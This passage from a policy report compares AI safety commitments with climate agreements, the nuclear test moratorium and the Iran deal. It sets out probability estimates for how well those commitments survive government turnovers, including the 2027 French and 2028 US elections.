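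*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests learning from the Montreal Protocol on ozone, which had clear science, alternative technologies and money for poorer countries. AI safety has no obvious equivalent of the substitute chemicals that let manufacturers keep selling refrigerators. A Lawfare article presents the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a possible model for checking AI agreements. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such proposals, relays the objection that governments don't agree about AI's risks the way they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

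Admirers of the Paris Agreement mostly credit it with wide membership, while critics fault its ambition and delivery, so both can be right. An AI agreement on the same model would probably keep most of its members through changes of government, without ensuring that they took much action.

### Where AI differs from climate

Almost every country emits greenhouse gases, but companies in the United States and China build most frontier models. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, more than 190 parties stayed. If it abandoned its AI promises, the remaining signatories would control few of the leading developers. Electing one hostile government can therefore do more damage to AI commitments than to climate commitments, even if that government is no more likely to break its word. In principle, two countries could also reach a deal more easily than 200. Chatham House, a British foreign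 policy institute, sees little prospect of such a deal, because the United States can regulate its companies at home and China can't accept outside inspection of confidential model weights.

AI also moves much faster. Countries renew their climate pledges every five years, while Anthropic revised its safety policy about once every four months between September 2023 and July 2026. Each revision is an opportunity to weaken a promise. But the speed also makes it easier to hold leaders accountable. A president who sets an emissions target for 2035 will probably be out of office by then, but one who promises to test new models has to do it within months.

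Governments are less likely to keep delivering on AI safety commitments than on climate commitments, because outsiders can't see most AI safety work. They are probably more likely to remain members, since a government that can quietly stop delivering has little reason to leave. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, argues that states' ability to reach any agreement may depend on whether they can check one another's compliance. It outlines workable methods for doing this, some of which use computations that protect private information. But it also expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

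Rivalry is probably the most serious difference. act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, argues that cooperation on most global problems gets easier once the damage from not cooperating becomes visible. With AI, the reward for going first is so large and could come so soon that this may never happen. Melnick and Smith's model shows how rivalry could break an existing promise. A reluctant government with L = 2 and a shaming penalty of 0.25 will keep pledges of up to 1.0. If a competitor's progress makes restraint more expensive and raises L to 2.5, the limit becomes:

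(1 + √(2 × 2.5 × 0.25)) / 2.5 ≈ 0.85

The government would then break a pledge of 0.9 that it would previously have kept.

Climate campaigners long saw China as an obstacle, but it now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, climatexai sees a similar argument about China in debates over AI. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that a rival won't contribute, though China had a commercial reason to build solar panels and has no comparable market for AI safety.

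In climate policy, governments make pledges and then have to get companies to change. AI companies make many of their promises themselves, and an election doesn't replace their executives. That should help the promises last, but companies can loosen their own rules. Of the six companies with conditions for halting both development and deployment, at least Anthropic has since dropped its general promise to pause. If one in six of the remaining companies did this every year, about 48 percent (5/6)⁴ would still have such a promise after a four-year presidential term.

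Governments also depend on these companies for money and expertise. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* lists the shift of power from the public to the private sector as one of the main obstacles to controlling AI. Chatham House notes that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which is less than major private labs spend in a week.

Finally, an AI incident can revive a lapsed promise, though the promise gives no protection until then. A flood is hard to blame on one government's broken climate pledge, but when a model breaks into another company's systems, investigators can usually identify the model and its developer. The incidents of 2026 came before the White House Accord, the Paris Call and OpenAI's partial halt to training, but these were closely related responses to one bad year and count as little more than a single case.

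### Nuclear tests and the Iran deal

Two nuclear promises offer a check on explanations drawn from climate policy, because one survived repeated changes of government and the other didn't.

The United States hasn't set off a nuclear test explosion since 1992. A nine-month moratorium took effect that October under a law signed by George H. W. Bush, and Bill Clinton extended it (Congressional Research Service, 2008). In 1999, the Senate voted 51 to 48 to reject a treaty banning such tests. George W. Bush also opposed the treaty and shortened the time needed to prepare a test, but he kept the moratorium (Congressional Research Service, 2008). It has now lasted through six changes of party in the White House.

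Trump has come closest to ending the moratorium on nuclear testing. His officials discussed a test in 2020, but his first administration then reaffirmed the moratorium, as did Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). In October and November 2025, Trump suggested that testing could restart, but that December the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether policy would change. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) still described a resumption as a threat in October 2026. The month before, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American arsenal, had set off an underground explosion in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

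The moratorium suits the United States even under presidents who dislike the treaty. Since 1993, a research programme has maintained confidence in the arsenal without nuclear explosions. The country also carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so tests, so it has more data than its rivals. This rivalry helps keep the moratorium in place. Experts told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

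The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had stronger verification but didn't last nearly as long. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany agreed to lift sanctions. Iran became the most inspected country in the world, but this didn't reassure the deal's opponents, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored American sanctions.

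Iran started exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019 and stopped allowing its extra inspections in February 2021, according to Legis1. Talks to revive the deal failed, Business Recorder's *Premature end to Iran nuclear deal after reimposed UN sanctions* reported. The deal effectively ended on 28 September 2025, when UN sanctions returned at the request of its European members, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025). The remaining sanctions had been due to expire three weeks later. In November 2026, Iran was still refusing inspectors access to the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June 2025 (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*).

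| | Test moratorium | Iran deal |
|---|---|---|
| What an American president had to do | Refrain from testing | Keep renewing sanctions waivers |
| Cost to a hostile successor | Low | High, in the successor's view |
| Verification | Good, except for very small tests | Unusually strict |
| Response expected from others | Rivals would test too | Iran would expand its programme |
| Result | Still in place after 34 years | American exit after three years |

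Strict verification evidently can't save a promise that the successor thinks is a bad deal, but a lack of verification can still make a promise easier to abandon. Trump threatened to resume nuclear testing in response to accusations that China and Russia had carried out very small tests, which existing monitors can miss. The data on the alleged Chinese test are inconclusive. AI safety work is much harder to observe than a nuclear test, so a leader who wants to abandon an AI promise could easily accuse a rival of cheating.

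The moratorium also lasts if nobody acts, whereas the Iran deal ended when a president stopped renewing waivers. Most AI promises are closer to the Iran deal, because someone has to keep testing models, publishing results and paying staff. A promise to halt a dangerous model is a promise to refrain from something, but a company already training the model has to interrupt its work to keep that promise.

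The Iran deal also shows that a successor who supports an agreement can't always undo the damage of leaving it. Biden brought the United States back into the Paris Agreement within weeks because the other members had carried on without it, but Iran had changed its behaviour by the time he took office. If AI commitments come to depend on mutual restraint between the United States and China, one country's exit could do similarly lasting damage.

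### From climate frequencies to a forecast

Two published predictions give some guidance, though neither includes a probability. In February 2025, the Harvard International Review predicted that Trump would be less willing to join multilateral efforts on AI, but noted that he had joined one during his first term. That has held up fairly well, given his administration's refusal in Paris and its later endorsement in New Delhi. Chatham House thinks lasting international governance may emerge only after a crisis makes inaction worse than coordination.

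The probabilities below are the report's own estimates. They cover governments' promises and give the chance that each of the four measures will be in at least as good a state two years after a turnover as before it.

The climate samples are so small that raw frequencies would be misleading. Delivery weakened or stopped after all seven hostile turnovers, but seven cases are too few to show that it can never survive one. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so *k* survivals in *n* cases give an estimate of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For delivery after a hostile turnover, the estimate is 1/9, or about 11 percent.

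| Measure | Survived hostile turnover | Starting estimate | Survived other turnover | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 3 of 7 | 44% | 9 of 9 | 91% |
| Ambition | 1 of 7 | 22% | 9 of 9 | 91% |
| Delivery | 0 of 7 | 11% | 7 of 9 | 73% |
| Institutions | 1 of 7 | 22% | 9 of 9 | 91% |

The next table adjusts these figures for the differences between climate and AI. All numbers are percentages or percentage points, and the sizes of the adjustments are judgements.

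| Turnover and measure | Start | Vague terms and hidden work | Rivalry and speed | Security value and incidents | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile: membership | 44 | +30 | −5 | 0 | 69 | 55–85 |
| Hostile: ambition | 22 | 0 | −10 | +10 | 22 | 10–40 |
| Hostile: delivery | 11 | −5 | −5 | +15 | 16 | 5–30 |
| Hostile: institutions | 22 | 0 | 0 | +20 | 42 | 25–60 |
| Other: membership | 91 | +4 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 90–99 |
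| Other: ambition | 91 | 0 | −20 | +5 | 76 | 60–90 |
| Other: delivery | 73 | −10 | −10 | +5 | 58 | 40–75 |
| Other: institutions | 91 | 0 | −10 | +5 | 86 | 75–95 |

The largest adjustment to the climate estimates is a higher chance that a country remains a member after a leader hostile to the commitment takes office. A government gains almost nothing by renouncing a declaration that contains no targets, and the climate cases overrepresent dramatic exits. The chance that institutions survive also rises substantially, because even a leader who dislikes the phrase "AI safety" may want an office that can tell whether a model helps hackers. Rivalry lowers ambition the most, because it gives every government a reason to ask less of its own companies.

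The Trump administration's record influenced these adjustments, so it can't also confirm them. The four other changes of government in the AI record left every measure intact, which suggests that the estimates for ordinary turnovers may be slightly too low, although those governments inherited few demanding promises.

### Surviving more than one election

Even a fairly durable promise can fail over several changes of government. A promise with a 60 percent chance of surviving each hostile turnover has about a 22 percent chance of surviving three (0.6³). At the estimates above, membership would survive three hostile turnovers about 33 percent of the time, and institutions about 7 percent.

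This assumes that a lapsed promise never returns. Suppose instead that a friendly government takes office between each pair of hostile ones and restores half of the lapsed promises:

| After | Chance the promise is in force |
|---|---|
| First hostile turnover | 60% |
| Friendly turnover | 60% + half of 40% = 80% |
| Second hostile turnover | 0.6 × 80% = 48% |
| Friendly turnover | 48% + half of 52% = 74% |
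| Third hostile turnover | 0.6 × 74% = 44% |

The promise is now twice as likely to be in force at the end, though it will often have lapsed along the way. This calculation is more realistic for climate targets, because friendlier governments have often repaired the damage. The 22 percent figure is closer for a deal that others stop honouring after one exit, as Iran did.

Promises also differ in strength. If half have a 90 percent chance of surviving each hostile turnover and half have a 30 percent chance, the average for the first turnover is still 60 percent. After three turnovers, about 38 percent of the promises survive, nearly all of them from the stronger half. A promise that has already survived one hostile government is therefore more likely to survive the next than a new promise is. This is a reason to expect the nuclear test moratorium to last longer than an AI accord signed in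 2026, even with the same president threatening both.

### Tests in 2027 and 2028

France will elect a new president in spring 2027, and Emmanuel Macron can't run for a third consecutive term. The National Rally, a nationalist party that opposes him, led opinion polls at the end of 2025. The party may not oppose the Paris Call on AI safety that Macron hosted, so the forecast assumes a 20 percent chance that the winner will be hostile to the call.

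The United States votes on 7 November 2028, and Trump can't be elected again. The forecast assumes a 30 percent chance that the next president will oppose the main AI safety promises then in force. A Democratic president could dislike the White House Accord because it is Trump's or because it is too weak, but replacing it with stricter rules would count as raising ambition.

Each estimate is an average weighted by the chance of a hostile winner. For delivery in the United States, the estimate is 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 58, or about 45 percent.

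| Measure | France, after 2027 election | United States, after 2028 election |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hostile successor (assumed) | 20% | 30% |
| Membership survives | 90% (85–95) | 87% (80–95) |
| Ambition survives | 65% (50–80) | 60% (45–75) |
| Delivery survives | 50% (35–65) | 45% (30–60) |
| Institutions survive | 77% (65–90) | 73% (60–85) |

The ranges don't include uncertainty about who will win. If the chance of a hostile American president were 50 percent, the estimate for delivery would fall from 45 to 37 percent.

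In France, the clearest test of delivery is whether the new government publishes its non-sensitive evaluation results and helps build the shared repository that the Élysée announced with the Call. The main institution to watch is INESIA, the French AI safety institute. It brings together existing agencies and has no legal structure of its own, so a new government could let it become inactive without formally closing anything.

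Geneva will host the next AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reported that the Swiss government set the summit's broad outlines in August 2026. The new French president will have been in office for about a month when the summit opens. Whether France sends a senior delegation and mentions the Paris Call will be early evidence of its intentions, though a government that new may not have settled its policy.

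Two outcomes in Geneva would be easy to check:

- *The United States endorses the main text: 40 percent (25–60).* Under Trump it has endorsed one of three recent AI texts, those of Paris in 2025, New Delhi, and the Paris Call. The small-sample correction gives (1 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 40 percent. A weaker text would raise the chance.
- *The summit officially reviews who has kept earlier promises: 25 percent (15–35).* The 2025 Paris summit didn't review the companies' safety frameworks when they fell due. One failure in one case gives 1/3, which the forecast lowers because governments are unlikely to agree on criticising their own companies.

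A review of earlier promises would be the more useful result, because it would give governments and companies a reason to expect another review. If there is no review, Britain wants to take AI standards to the G20 later in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

The American forecast will take longer to check. A new president takes office on 20 January 2029, so the two-year forecast runs until January 2031. Companies will have released many new models by then, and readers can get an early answer by checking whether the government still tests models before release and whether the six signatories of the Accord still pay for outside audits.
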